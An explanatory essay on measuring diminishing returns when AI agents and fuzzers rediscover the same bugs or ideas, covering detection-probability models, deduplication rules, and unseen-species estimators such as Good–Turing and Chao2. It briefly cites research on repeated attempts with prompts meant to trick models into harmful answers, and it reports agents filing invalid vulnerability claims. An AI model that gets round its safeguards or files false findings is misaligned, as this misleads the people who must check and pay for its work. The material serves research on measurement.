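# Diminishing returns in AI-driven research and how to measure them when agents repeat findings

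## What diminishing returns mean when findings repeat

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it read files, run programs and choose its next step based on the results. People now use agents to look for unrecorded faults in computer programs, quicker ways to train neural networks, and proofs of open mathematical problems. Diminishing returns set in when each further dollar spent on this work buys less discovery than the one before. The idea comes from economics, where textbooks illustrate it with fertiliser on a field or workers in a factory. In those examples, each unit of output is worth about the same, but an agent that starts afresh may report a bug that an earlier one already found, and the second report is worth close to nothing.

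The number of discoveries per year doesn't measure how many discoveries each dollar produces. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gathers public records of discovery, which it defines as any advance in public knowledge. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 up to 24 June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. One possible explanation in the survey is that people are spending much more money on the search. If spending rose tenfold and findings fourfold, each dollar produced fewer findings even though the total rose. Plotting findings, net of repeats, against spending would show whether returns are diminishing.

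### Spending, return and elasticity

Spending on an agent covers tokens, experiment compute and checking. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the AI company bills for them. Experiment compute is the machine time the agent uses to try out its ideas. Checking is the work, done by a person or a program, of deciding whether a report is true and new.

Published costs often cover only the tokens. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) priced their agents' searches this way. They left out the cost of the automated judge that sorted the reports and of the virtual machines, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol alone ran 13,283 experiments. Checking can cost as much as the search. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, audit twenty code repositories, which cost $15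 a run on average and produced 2,774 findings. Matching findings against a list of known bugs cost $5 to $8 per thousand, or $14 to $22 for one $15 run, not including the cost of checking whether the unmatched findings are real.

The total return on a budget is the number of distinct findings, meaning valid results counted once each, however many reports describe them. Average return is that total divided by spending, and marginal return is what the next unit of spending adds. The $37 per flaw that Kim's team give for GPT-6 Sol is an average cost. An average can stay low long after the next flaw has become expensive to find, so whether to continue depends on the marginal return.

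Elasticity puts the two together. It is the percentage rise in distinct findings for a 1% rise in spending. If $D(S)$ is the number of distinct findings at spending $S$, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{dD}{dS}\cdot\frac{S}{D},$$

which is marginal return divided by average return. An elasticity of 1 means constant returns: each unit of spending buys as much as the one before. Below 1, returns diminish.

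Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, applies the same formula to the dollar value of output instead of the count. A firm that spends sensibly stops when the last dollar spent returns one dollar of value. The marginal return is then 1, so the elasticity equals spending divided by value. With an elasticity of 0.2, the firm spends $1 for every $5 of value. Steeply diminishing returns therefore go with low spending and a high value per dollar, and the share of a laboratory's budget spent on agents is a poor guide to what they contribute. The derivation assumes that the work of agents and the work of people simply add up. Cunningham also claims that agents' returns diminish faster than people's, but the note is unfinished and gives little evidence for this.

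### Four shapes of the curve

| Shape | Distinct findings at spending $S$ | Effect of doubling the spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $aS$ | doubles the total | 1 |
| Power law | $aS^b$, with $0<b<1$ | multiplies the total by $2^b$ | $b$ at every budget |
| Logarithmic | $c + a\log S$ | adds the same number every time | drifts down towards 0 |
| Saturating | $M(1-e^{-S/s})$ | adds less and less; the total never passes $M$ | drops quickly to 0 |

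The power law and the logarithm are easy to confuse on a short stretch of data, since both flatten and neither has a ceiling, but they diverge as spending grows. Suppose an agent has made 100 distinct findings and someone wants 200. Under a power law with $b=0.5$, that takes four times the money. Under a logarithm that yields 20 new findings per doubling of spending, it takes five doublings, or 32 times the money, and reaching 300 takes another 32-fold increase. A saturating curve may never reach 200, because it approaches saturation, the state in which further spending on the same agent finds almost nothing new.

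### The detection-probability model

A simple model produces all four shapes. Call one independent attempt by an agent, started without knowledge of earlier attempts, a run. Suppose finding $k$ turns up in a single run with probability $p_k$, its detection probability. The chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-p_k)^n$, so the expected number of distinct findings after $n$ runs is

$$D(n)=\sum_k \left[1-(1-p_k)^n\right].$$

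The next run adds finding $k$ only if the first $n$ runs missed it and the new one hits, so its expected contribution is

$$D(n+1)-D(n)=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n.$$

Every term in that second sum shrinks as $n$ grows or stays at zero, so the expected return from another run never rises in this model. The model assumes that runs are independent, cost the same and keep the same detection probabilities throughout.

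Take a program with 10 easy findings, each with $p=0.5$, and 100 rare ones, each with $p=0.01$. On average a run reports 5 easy findings and 1 rare one, so 6 in all. The rest is arithmetic:

| Runs so far | Reports | Distinct findings | The next run adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 30 | 14.6 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 60 | 19.6 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 300 | 49.5 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 600 | 73.4 | 0.37 |
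| 300 | 1,800 | 105.1 | 0.05 |

Every run produces six reports, so counting reports shows constant returns. The number of new distinct findings falls from 6 in the first run to about 0.91 in run 11, almost entirely because the easy findings run out. The decline then almost stops, and run 51 still adds about 0.6. Someone who saw only runs 11 to 30 could easily mistake the curve for constant returns at a low level.

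If each run costs $100, the first ten runs cost an average of $51 per distinct finding, while the next finding costs about $110. The elasticity also changes with the number of runs. Approximated using the next run's contribution, it is about 0.38 after five runs, 0.61 after fifty and 0.14 after three hundred, so a value estimated over one range of budgets may be badly wrong for another.

The shape of the curve depends on how many findings have a detection probability $p$ near zero. If every detection probability is tiny compared with $1/n$, runs rarely repeat a finding and returns are constant. If there are finitely many findings and none is very rare, the curve saturates. The other two shapes require ever rarer findings. If the count of findings with detection probability above $q$ grows like $q^{-b}$ as $q$ shrinks, the number of distinct findings follows a power law, growing like $n^b$.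 If that count grows only like $\log(1/q)$, the curve is logarithmic, and the number of distinct findings grows like $\log n$.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived a closely related result for repeated attempts at a fixed list of tasks. They used 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts meant to trick a model into harmful answers. For each item, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. Yet the average success rate across items often approached 100% only as a power law, because a few nearly impossible items slowed its rise. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, every prompt succeeded within the sampling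 budget, so the distribution had no such power law near zero and the average success rate approached 100% faster than any power law.

Their lists had a known length, so their power law describes how the unsolved share shrinks. In open-ended search, nobody knows the length of the list. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times over the same repositories. On average, another run of the same model repeated 57% of a Luna run's findings and 63% of a Muse Spark run's. They describe the process as a stable core of high-probability findings plus an infinite pool of rare ones. The 10-plus-100 example has a similar structure, but its pool is finite and must eventually be exhausted. By calculation, two runs in that example share about 42% of their findings. Estimators of what remains unfound are meant to infer the size of the pool from how often runs repeat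 each other's findings.

### Who pays for a repeat

So far, a repeat has meant a duplicate, which is a valid report of a result already counted, and the count has covered runs of one agent. The buyer of those runs bears the cost of duplicates. For example, a company that audits its own code pays for the tokens a second time, then pays someone to recognize that the finding was already reported. This buyer cares about the number of distinct findings in the runs it bought.

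An agent can also rediscover something that somebody else had already found, whether or not it was published, and this can happen even on the first run. A funder who wants to add to public knowledge gains nothing when an agent rediscovers a proof published forty years ago. But the owner of a program may still find a rediscovered flaw useful if it has not been fixed. Rediscovery also makes a model's ability harder to measure, because the model may have remembered the answer from its training data. Kim and colleagues checked for this by dating the later Windows repairs, and concluded that at most 27 of 248 findings (11%) could reflect a public update that a model might have seen.

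When independent teams find the same thing, each records a distinct finding at the full cost of its own search, and the repeat shows up only when somebody pools the results. Maintainers spend time reading the same report several times, and the public has in effect funded the search more than once. A team may also lose out directly if a bounty programme pays only the first to report. Kim's team count both ways. Their comparison of models credits a flaw once to every model that found it, while their total of 146 previously unknown defects counts each flaw only once across all searches.

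Using a different model doesn't make a search independent either. Paina's team looked at bugs that maintainers later fixed, and another model found a bug 87% of the time if all nine Luna runs had found it, compared with 5% of the time if none had.

### Many runs or one campaign

The same money can instead buy a campaign, which is one continuing search in which the agent keeps its earlier findings and works until the budget is spent. In the example, with a budget worth ten runs, if the record of earlier findings only stops the agent from filing duplicates, the campaign ends with the same 19.6 distinct findings as ten separate runs, but with fewer findings to check. If the agent could turn every would-be duplicate into something new, it would end with 60. It could also finish below 19.6 by spending most of the budget on a wrong idea that a fresh start would have dropped. In a campaign, the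 agent learns the program once instead of ten times and may reach findings that need more preparation than a short run allows, while separate runs spread the risk of a bad start.

The Windows searches were campaigns, and their curves depart from the model for independent runs. GPT-6 Sol made 51 distinct findings in the first million output tokens per campaign, 22 in the second and 43 in the third. With independent runs, the expected number of new findings cannot rise from one million tokens to the next. Some of the rise may be luck, since GPT-6 Sol ran only one campaign per target and most of its findings came from three of the twelve targets.

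xAI's Grok 4.7 went the other way. It submitted 18, 12 and 12 reports over the same stretches, of which 18, 6 and 1 were distinct findings. Duplicates were not the main reason for gaps like this one. Across all seven models, 28 of 334 reports were valid duplicates and 58 failed the checks altogether. An agent that can see its own earlier reports may run dry by filing claims that don't hold up, and the buyer still has to pay for checking them.

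*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison. It held the total token budget fixed and compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On the research-level problems of FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. Splitting began to help at about 219,000 tokens on the exam but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, presumably because a short attempt at a hard problem ends before making useful progress. Each task has one answer, and ten attempts count as a success if any one is right, so the figures measure the chance of solving a problem rather than the number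 of distinct findings. The FrontierMath set also had only twelve problems.

Limits on time or steps can end a search early and produce a plateau that has little to do with the model. In the same experiments, McFadyen and colleagues had software stop an attempt after three or more equivalent answers in a row. On three of their benchmarks, 92% to 100% of the unsolved attempts ended because the model was repeating itself, with budget left over. Different instructions might have led some of those attempts to new answers.

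### A fixed model and a succession of models

The analysis so far assumes a fixed model. An agent's reach is the set of findings it could make given an unlimited budget. For findings outside that set, the detection probability $p_k$ is zero and more runs don't help. This limit also matters when choosing between paying an agent and paying a person. A better model can bring new findings within reach, raise $p_k$ for those already within reach, or make each run cheaper.

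McFadyen's team separated these effects across six benchmarks. They measured reach more narrowly, as the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two separate attempts. Reach grew with newer models on all six benchmarks. Reliability, or how often a model solves the tasks it can solve, improved on five. The number of tokens per solved task fell clearly on only four. Progress between models thus came mostly from solving more tasks and solving them more often, and less from using fewer tokens for the same work.

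In the 10-plus-100 example, suppose that after ten runs a new model replaces the old one and detects each rare finding with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01. Run 11 then adds about 4.5 distinct findings, where the old model would have added 0.91 (arithmetic). The 4.5 is somewhat high because it assumes that the new model's misses are unrelated to the old one's, and the overlap between models in PROBE suggests that they are related. Still, a chart of discoveries by calendar date, such as the one for curl, combines the productive early runs of several models, so it can keep rising while the returns on each model fall.

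## Identifying duplicates and estimating what remains unfound

The detection-probability model assumes that someone can tell when two reports describe the same finding. This requires a rule for what counts as the same finding, and the same reports can yield nine findings or several hundred depending on the rule. Once the rule is set, repeats help estimate how much remains unfound. If almost every finding has turned up in several runs, there is probably little left that the agent can find, whereas there is probably a lot left if most have turned up only once.

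### When two reports describe the same finding

Software testers had to deal with duplicate findings long before AI agents were used for research. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and keeping the ones that crash it. A single bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs, so fuzzing tools group crashes by a signature taken from the call stack, the list of function calls in progress at the moment of the crash. The tools treat crashes with the same top few entries as one bug.

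The number of stack entries to include in a crash signature is a matter of judgement, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) illustrates with a small program. A faulty function, which two callers can reach, corrupts a piece of text, and the program crashes two calls later, when it tries to output the text. A three-entry signature correctly treats the crashes from both callers as one bug. A five-entry signature includes the callers and so counts the bug as two. A two-entry signature contains only the output functions, which are not at fault, so it merges this bug with any other that corrupts text before output. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), some tools keep two signatures for this reason, a coarse one made of function names and a fine one that adds line numbers and the rest of the stack.

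Klees's team also measured the error on a real program, cxxfilt, which decodes the names in compiled C++ programs. They fuzzed it and collected 57,142 crashing inputs, then ran every input on 812 later versions of the program to see which change stopped each crash. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes. Three-entry signatures gave 595 groups for these nine bugs, or about 66 per bug. The fuzzer's own uniqueness test, which looks at the parts of the code that ran, gave 57,044 groups.

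The opposite error also occurred, with about 16% of signatures covering crashes from more than one bug. These two errors don't cancel out. The most common bug had 362 signatures, while a bug with only two crashing inputs shared both of its signatures with other bugs and would have disappeared from the count. The choice of unit also affected the comparison between the two fuzzers. One produced significantly more crashes than the other ($p=10^{-10}$), but the difference in bugs fell just short of significance ($p=0.066$).

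Signatures do somewhat better on agents' reports, which are fewer and more selective, but they still overcount defects. Kim and colleagues took 48 reports of ten Windows defects that Microsoft had since repaired, grouped them by call stack, and got 20 groups. For one defect in a file-system driver, five models' reports had four different stacks.

A second approach compares text using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meaning get similar numbers. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) embeds stack traces and error reports and groups the ones that lie close together. The paper reports a noticeable improvement over hand-written stack comparisons in a test on more than 300,000 crashes with 50 true labels. The result depends heavily on a distance threshold. GPTrace tries several thresholds and, among groupings of similar quality,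 picks the one with the fewest groups, because each extra group is more work for a developer. If a large group hides a second bug, that bug will probably resurface after the first is fixed.

A preference for merging reports is sensible when repairing software, but it biases measurements of returns, because merging different bugs hides discoveries and makes the search appear to run out of new bugs too early. Text similarity is especially unreliable for families of similar bugs. Ten functions that each lack a length check will yield ten nearly identical reports of ten different bugs. Two reports of the same bug may also look unrelated if one describes the symptom and the other the faulty line.

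Comparing root causes avoids some of this. Paina and colleagues asked a language model whether fixing the root cause of one report would also resolve the other, and its answers agreed closely with expert labels. But the root cause depends on how far back one looks. Suppose ten functions pass unchecked lengths to the same copying routine. This is one bug if the routine should check the length and ten if the callers should.

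Kim's team try to settle such cases by counting two reports as duplicates if they share the earliest faulty operation, so that one minimal fix would block both. The fix must be minimal because deleting a whole feature would repair every bug in it. The rule can still split one bug into several if the judge infers ten small repairs where a maintainer would make one, or merge separate bugs if it infers one repair where a maintainer would make several. Their automated judge also infers the fix without applying it.

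Identifying duplicates by applying real fixes can also go wrong. Klees's team found one historical change that combined five fixes, which they had to separate by hand. In the Windows study, 54 of the more serious findings no longer crashed a later version of Windows. The update had repaired the reported defect in 48 cases, but in the other six it had blocked the test program at a different point in its execution.

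The judge recognized all 48 reports of the ten patched defects as duplicates. This tests only whether it wrongly separates reports of the same defect, because the set contained no pairs of different defects with similar crashes. In the experiment comparing analysis tools, human reviewers reversed 7 of the judge's 70 merges, which gives some idea of how often it wrongly combines different defects. They also added 7 merges that it had missed.

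Even a good pairwise rule can produce bad groups. For example, if report B mentions two faults, it can easily match both A and C, even though A and C describe different bugs. Paina's team merges all reports connected by a chain of matches, so one such report can join two findings, and the team validated individual pairs rather than the merged groups. Merging is also expensive. Their ten GPT-5.6 Luna runs produced 27,737 findings, which were reduced to 7,472 distinct ones after 180,287 comparisons. The comparisons cost $1,007, while the runs cost about $150 (calculated).

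### Repeated research ideas

Research ideas have no call stack to compare and no fix to test, so duplicates usually have to be identified from their text. In an early example, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, produce 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. They embedded the ideas and counted two as duplicates if their cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two embeddings point the same way, exceeded 0.8. About 200 of every 4,000 ideas (5%) remained after they removed duplicates. As the model generated more ideas, a smaller share were new, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

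The same study is better known for finding that expert reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The two results are compatible because reviewers judged ideas one at a time, after duplicates were removed, so a model that repeats a few hundred unusual ideas thousands of times can still score well on novelty.

It is less clear how far the plateau reflects the model's limits. Si's team chose the 0.8 threshold by inspecting pairs, and a different threshold would have given a different count. They also put the titles of all earlier ideas into the prompt and asked the model to avoid repeating them. The experiment was therefore a single campaign, and its curve is weak evidence of what 4,000 independent runs would have produced.

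Later work supports the general picture but doesn't repeat the count. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets of ideas, including business ideas and unusual uses for everyday objects. Ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 resembled each other more than people's ideas did in every comparison, though the gap varied widely. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes independent model sessions as producing less varied product ideas than independent people. It adds that a model's early outputs constrain its later ones, which is a reason to doubt that showing a model its past ideas always widens the search. Both papers deal with average similarity, which can't replace a count of distinct ideas because a pool can have high average similarity and still keep gaining new ones.

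### From a table of findings to a forecast

With the duplicates settled, the data fit in a table with a row for each finding and a column for each run. Here is an invented one, where 1 means that the run reported the finding:

| Finding | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Runs reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
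| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct findings against the number of runs. Taken from left to right, the runs add 3, 1, 1 and 0 new findings, and the search looks finished. Taken from right to left, they add 3, 1, 0 and 1. Since the runs were independent, their order means nothing, and the remedy is to average over all possible orders. If $x_k$ runs out of $n$ reported finding $k$, the average number of distinct findings in $m$ runs is

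$$\hat D(m)=\sum_k\left[1-\binom{n-x_k}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that a random choice of $m$ runs contains none of the $x_k$ runs that reported the finding. For the table, the curve's values are 2.75, 3.83, 4.5 and 5 as $m$ goes from 1 to 4. The averaging assumes that runs are interchangeable, so it would be wrong to apply it to a campaign, where the work done with the third million tokens builds on the work done with the second.

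The last step of the averaged curve, 0.5, can be calculated directly. A finding is new in the last run only if it is a singleton, meaning that exactly one run has reported it so far. Each singleton's run has a one in $n$ chance of coming last, so with $f_1$ singletons, the last run adds $f_1/n$ new findings on average. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. As a forecast of the next run, it is slightly too high on average, because the expected number of new findings falls with each run.

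In the 10-plus-100 example, about 9.2 of the 19.6 distinct findings after ten runs are singletons. Good–Turing therefore forecasts 0.92 new findings in run 11, close to the true value of 0.91. Assuming 0.92 for each of the next ten runs would give 9.2 new findings, compared with 8.7 under the model.

These are expected values, and the results of a real set of ten runs would vary around them. The number of singletons has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the forecast would typically be off by about 0.3. The estimate doesn't require findings to be equally easy to find. Findings may also come in clusters, for example because a run that opens a certain file reports everything wrong with it. Clustering makes the forecast noisier but leaves it right on average, as long as the runs are independent and work in the same way.

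### Estimating the total

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) traces the problem to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. On his return he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another trip would bring. If the trip yields only one specimen, the question is how likely that specimen is to be new, and if the trip lasts forever, it is how many species exist, or in software, how many bugs there are. Statisticians later asked the same about the words Shakespeare knew, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies the same question to the theorems that language models know. Forecasting one more run is easier than estimating the total, because the run takes place under conditions very like those already observed, while the total includes findings so rare that the data provide little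 evidence about them.

The oldest method for totals is two-sample capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second sample. If a fifth of the second sample has marks, the first sample was probably about a fifth of the population. For two runs that report $a$ and $b$ findings with $c$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{ab}{c}.$$

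This estimate assumes that the two runs are independent and that all findings are equally likely to turn up. If some findings are easier to find than others, the estimate is too low, because both runs tend to report the easy ones and their overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. In the example, two runs report 6 findings each and share about 2.5, which gives an estimated total of 14 when the true total is 110. Comparing two batches of five runs each raises the estimate only to 22.

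The formula also underestimates the total in real runs. For two average Luna runs in Paina's study, which overlap by 57%, the total works out to about 4,900, yet the ten runs together produced 7,472. Using all ten runs doesn't help if the method still assumes equal probabilities. Paina's team fitted such a model to the counts and got a total of 7,577, only 105 more than they had already found, although the last five runs alone had added 1,783. They rejected it in favour of their infinite-pool model.

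Chao2, an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, drops the assumption of equal probabilities and in return promises only a lower bound. It uses the singletons and the number of findings that exactly two runs reported, $f_2$:

$$\hat N_{\text{Chao2}}=D+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of distinct findings so far, and the second term estimates how many remain unfound. Findings nobody has seen yet are probably at least as hard to find as the singletons. If there are many singletons and few findings seen twice, the singletons must have low detection probabilities, and for each one that a run found, the runs must have missed many others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the formula applied to expected counts never exceeds the true total, and equals it only if every finding has the same detection probability.

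After ten runs of the example, $f_1$ is about 9.2 and $f_2$ about 0.85. The estimate is

$$19.6+0.9\times\frac{9.2^2}{2\times0.85}\approx 64,$$

against a true total of 110. The easy findings cause the gap. They supply about half of the findings seen twice and almost none of the singletons, so they make the rare findings look easier than they are. If the analyst could remove the easy ones, the formula would give exactly 100 for the rest. But nobody can sort findings that way in advance, and a real pool has many levels of difficulty.

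The estimate is also unstable with so few runs. In about 42% of ten-run experiments on this example, no finding appears exactly twice, and the formula divides by zero. Corrected versions avoid dividing by zero but can give much lower values. A Chao2 estimate of 64 supports the claim that many findings remain, but it is too unreliable to use as a stopping point.

### Where agents break the assumptions

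All of these estimates concern what the same setup would find if it kept running. Runs that share a prompt, tools and a way of dividing up the work can be independent and still all miss the same places. When Paina's team asked Luna to audit each of the twenty repositories in a single session, it reported 65 findings in total. When they split the files into small groups and added more context to the prompt, it reported about 2,774. Repeating the single session and counting singletons would not have revealed most of that difference.

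Shared memory biases the estimates more directly. If a record of earlier findings only stops the agent from filing duplicates, ten attempts in the example still make 19.6 distinct findings, but every one is a singleton. Good–Turing then forecasts 1.96 new findings for the next attempt, more than twice the true 0.91. Capture–recapture and Chao2 give infinite totals because there are no repeats. If memory instead draws the agent back to its old ideas, repeats become too common and the estimates are too low. Attempts can also share memory in less obvious ways, such as through files left on a shared machine or a prompt that someone improved after reading the first results.

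A finding that the agent cannot make is never counted, so no estimator can detect a blind spot that all the runs share. Adding a different model helps only as far as its blind spots differ, and in Paina's study the other models shared most of Luna's blind spots. Two models with such similar strengths find too many of the same things, so capture–recapture again underestimates the total.

Different models also cannot be treated as runs of one agent. The seven models in Kim's study found 70 distinct defects that still crashed a later version of Windows, and only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Good–Turing would divide the other 54, each found by a single model, by seven and forecast about eight new defects from an eighth model. But GPT-6 Sol found 46 of the 70 and GPT-6 Luna found one, so the actual number depends almost entirely on which model comes next. Runs of one model have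 a milder version of this problem if some crash early or spend much less than the rest.

### How matching errors bias the answer

These estimates depend mostly on the number of singletons, which matching errors can raise or lower. Suppose that in the example the matcher misses three repeat reports of easy findings, out of about 60 reports. Each becomes a false singleton, and the forecast for the next run rises from 0.92 to about 1.2. Wrongly merging two singletons from different runs lowers the forecast, because two findings seen once become one finding seen twice.

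| Matching | Distinct findings | Singletons | Seen twice | Forecast for next run | Chao2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.6 | 9.2 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 64 |
| Three reports wrongly split | 22.6 | 12.2 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 101 |
| Two singletons wrongly merged | 18.6 | 7.2 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 31 |
| True value | 19.6 | | | 0.91 | 110 |

All the figures are calculated from the model's expected values. One wrong merge halves the estimated total. Three wrong splits bring the estimate close to the true total, but only because their error happens to offset Chao2's downward bias. Matching errors shift the forecast about as much as ordinary random variation does, but more runs don't reduce a systematic matching error the way they reduce random variation.

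Over a long search, wrong splits come to dominate. Suppose the matcher misses 5% of repeats and counts each one as a new finding. After 300 runs, 1,695 of the example's 1,800 reports are repeats, and the missed ones add about 85 false findings to the 105 real ones. The total is then 190, although the program contains only 110. The next run adds 0.05 real findings and 0.30 false ones, so the measured curve keeps rising in a straight line, as it would with constant returns, even though real discovery has almost stopped.

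Invalid reports have the same effect if no later run repeats them. One unrepeated false claim per run would raise the forecast in the example from 0.92 to 1.92. Paina and colleagues note, about their own model, that a fixed repository contains finitely many bugs, so if the number of distinct findings grows without limit, nearly all of them must eventually be false. A curve that never flattens is therefore a reason to check recent findings before concluding that the supply is inexhaustible.

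### A measurement procedure

1. Fix the agent and the budget. The agent here includes the model version, prompt, tools and reasoning effort, since a change to any of them changes the detection probabilities. Kim's team set budgets in output tokens because elapsed time depends on how fast the provider serves the model, and input tokens depend on caching. To compare returns in money, convert to dollars afterwards and add the costs of experiments and checking.

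2. Isolate the runs. Start each one from a fresh copy of the same environment, with no access to other runs' reports. Kim's team also blocked the network and Paina's removed the repositories' revision history, so that agents could not look up known bugs. To study a campaign, repeat the whole campaign and treat each repetition as one unit.

3. Validate reports before counting them, and test intermittent findings more than once. Of the 248 findings that Kim's team accepted, 62 crashed the system in only some of four replays. A single test would have thrown out some of these, and it would have made others look rarer than they were.

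4. Write down the identity rule, then deduplicate without regard to which run a report came from. Have a person check a sample of merges and a sample of near-misses, including different bugs with similar symptoms. Where the boundary is debatable, calculate the results under both a stricter and a looser rule. If returns look constant only under the stricter one, the matching may be producing the result.

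5. Record the cost at each first discovery. The total at the end of a run can't show whether its findings came early or late, and that determines whether a shorter run would have been the better purchase. Kim's team logged the output-token count at which the agent first wrote each report. With such a log, one can redraw the accumulation curve for any smaller budget without paying for new runs, provided that the agent didn't pace itself to fit the budget.

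6. Hold out some runs and forecast them from the rest. One held-out run is a weak test, because with an expected 0.91 new findings it will come up empty about 40% of the time. Use several, and rotate which ones are held out. Passing this test supports forecasts only over a similar distance. Paina's team fitted three curves to the first half of the maintainers' bug fixes and predicted how many of the known bugs would fall in the second half. The predictions were between 4% and 12% below the actual 1,049. Refitted to the full record, the same three types of curve put the number of bugs that maintainers would eventually fix at 13,030, 15,089 and 747,859.

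7. Weight findings by value. Kim's team used the maximum awards in a Microsoft bounty programme, where one flaw that lets a user gain higher privileges counts as much as sixteen that merely crash the system. By this measure DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 19 findings were worth $68,000 and Grok 4.7's 25 were worth $57,500, which reverses their order. Good–Turing carries over directly, by adding up the values of the singletons and dividing by the number of runs. Suppose that each rare finding in the example is worth ten easy ones. The first run then yields 15 units of value and run 11 about 9, a fall of 40%, while the number of new findings falls by 85%.

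## Random testing and AI agents on the same software

Fuzzing is a good place to test the detection-probability model because a fuzzer can try more than a thousand inputs a second and a crash takes little judgement to confirm. Most modern fuzzers track coverage, meaning which parts of the program an input runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it to make more inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes open-source projects. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to figures the ASW podcast quoted in a 2026 post.

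Fuzzers keep finding the same mistakes. The blog Shape of Code (2023) describes an experiment in which eight fuzzers ran a calculated total of more than 15,000 times on JasPer, an image-processing program, and found 77 distinct coding mistakes. Nobody fixed the mistakes during the experiment, and many fuzzers stop when the program crashes, so one easily triggered mistake can end many runs before the fuzzer finds anything new.

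### The exponential cost of new bugs

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated fuzzing as a way of sampling species. Each input is a specimen, and its species are the program behaviors it reveals, such as reaching a branch of the code or triggering a bug. Testers can then use statistical methods applied to butterfly collecting, such as Good–Turing estimation, to estimate how long it will take to reach the next 10% of branches, or how much risk remains after a week of fuzzing finds no vulnerability.

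Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used this model to work out how adding machines affects bug finding. Twice as many machines find the same known bugs in half the time. But within a fixed time, finding linearly more new bugs takes exponentially more machines. In their hypothetical example, Google goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs in a month. Finding another five would take 250 million machines. This is the logarithmic curve from the earlier table, in which every doubling adds the same number.

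The mechanism follows from the formula for independent runs, with inputs in place of runs. The chance that $n$ inputs find a given bug, $1-(1-p)^n$, is close to $np$ while $np$ is small. At first, doubling the machines therefore almost doubles the chance of finding the bug. The chance rises from about 12% to 63% over the three doublings that end at $n=1/p$, and reaches 98% after two more. Each bug thus goes from probably missed to almost certainly found within a few doublings.

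If the same number of bugs take about a thousand inputs to find as take about two thousand, four thousand, and so on into the billions, then each doubling of the inputs finds the same number of new bugs. Böhme and Falk simulated this with 1,000 species spread evenly over 32 doublings, which works out to about 31 new species per doubling. They call this a power-law distribution because a few species are very common and most are very rare, but the number of species discovered grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, not as a power of it.

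The result depends on this spread of difficulty. If only one bug is left, or all the remaining bugs are equally hard to find, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the expected number of bugs found, until few remain.

The measurements cover almost three hundred open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, using 32 times as many machines uncovered about four more vulnerabilities in eight minutes, a little under one per doubling. A straight line on the logarithmic scale explained 97% of the variation. But this count pools the programs and stops at the first crash in each, so it mostly reflects how much they differ in difficulty.

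In most of the individual programs fuzzed with Google's LibFuzzer, code coverage rose by a similar amount each time the number of machines doubled. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which coverage grew logarithmically. But the pattern did not hold for every program. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the XML library libxml2, coverage rose along one straight line and then along a steeper one, so extrapolating from the first would have underestimated later coverage.

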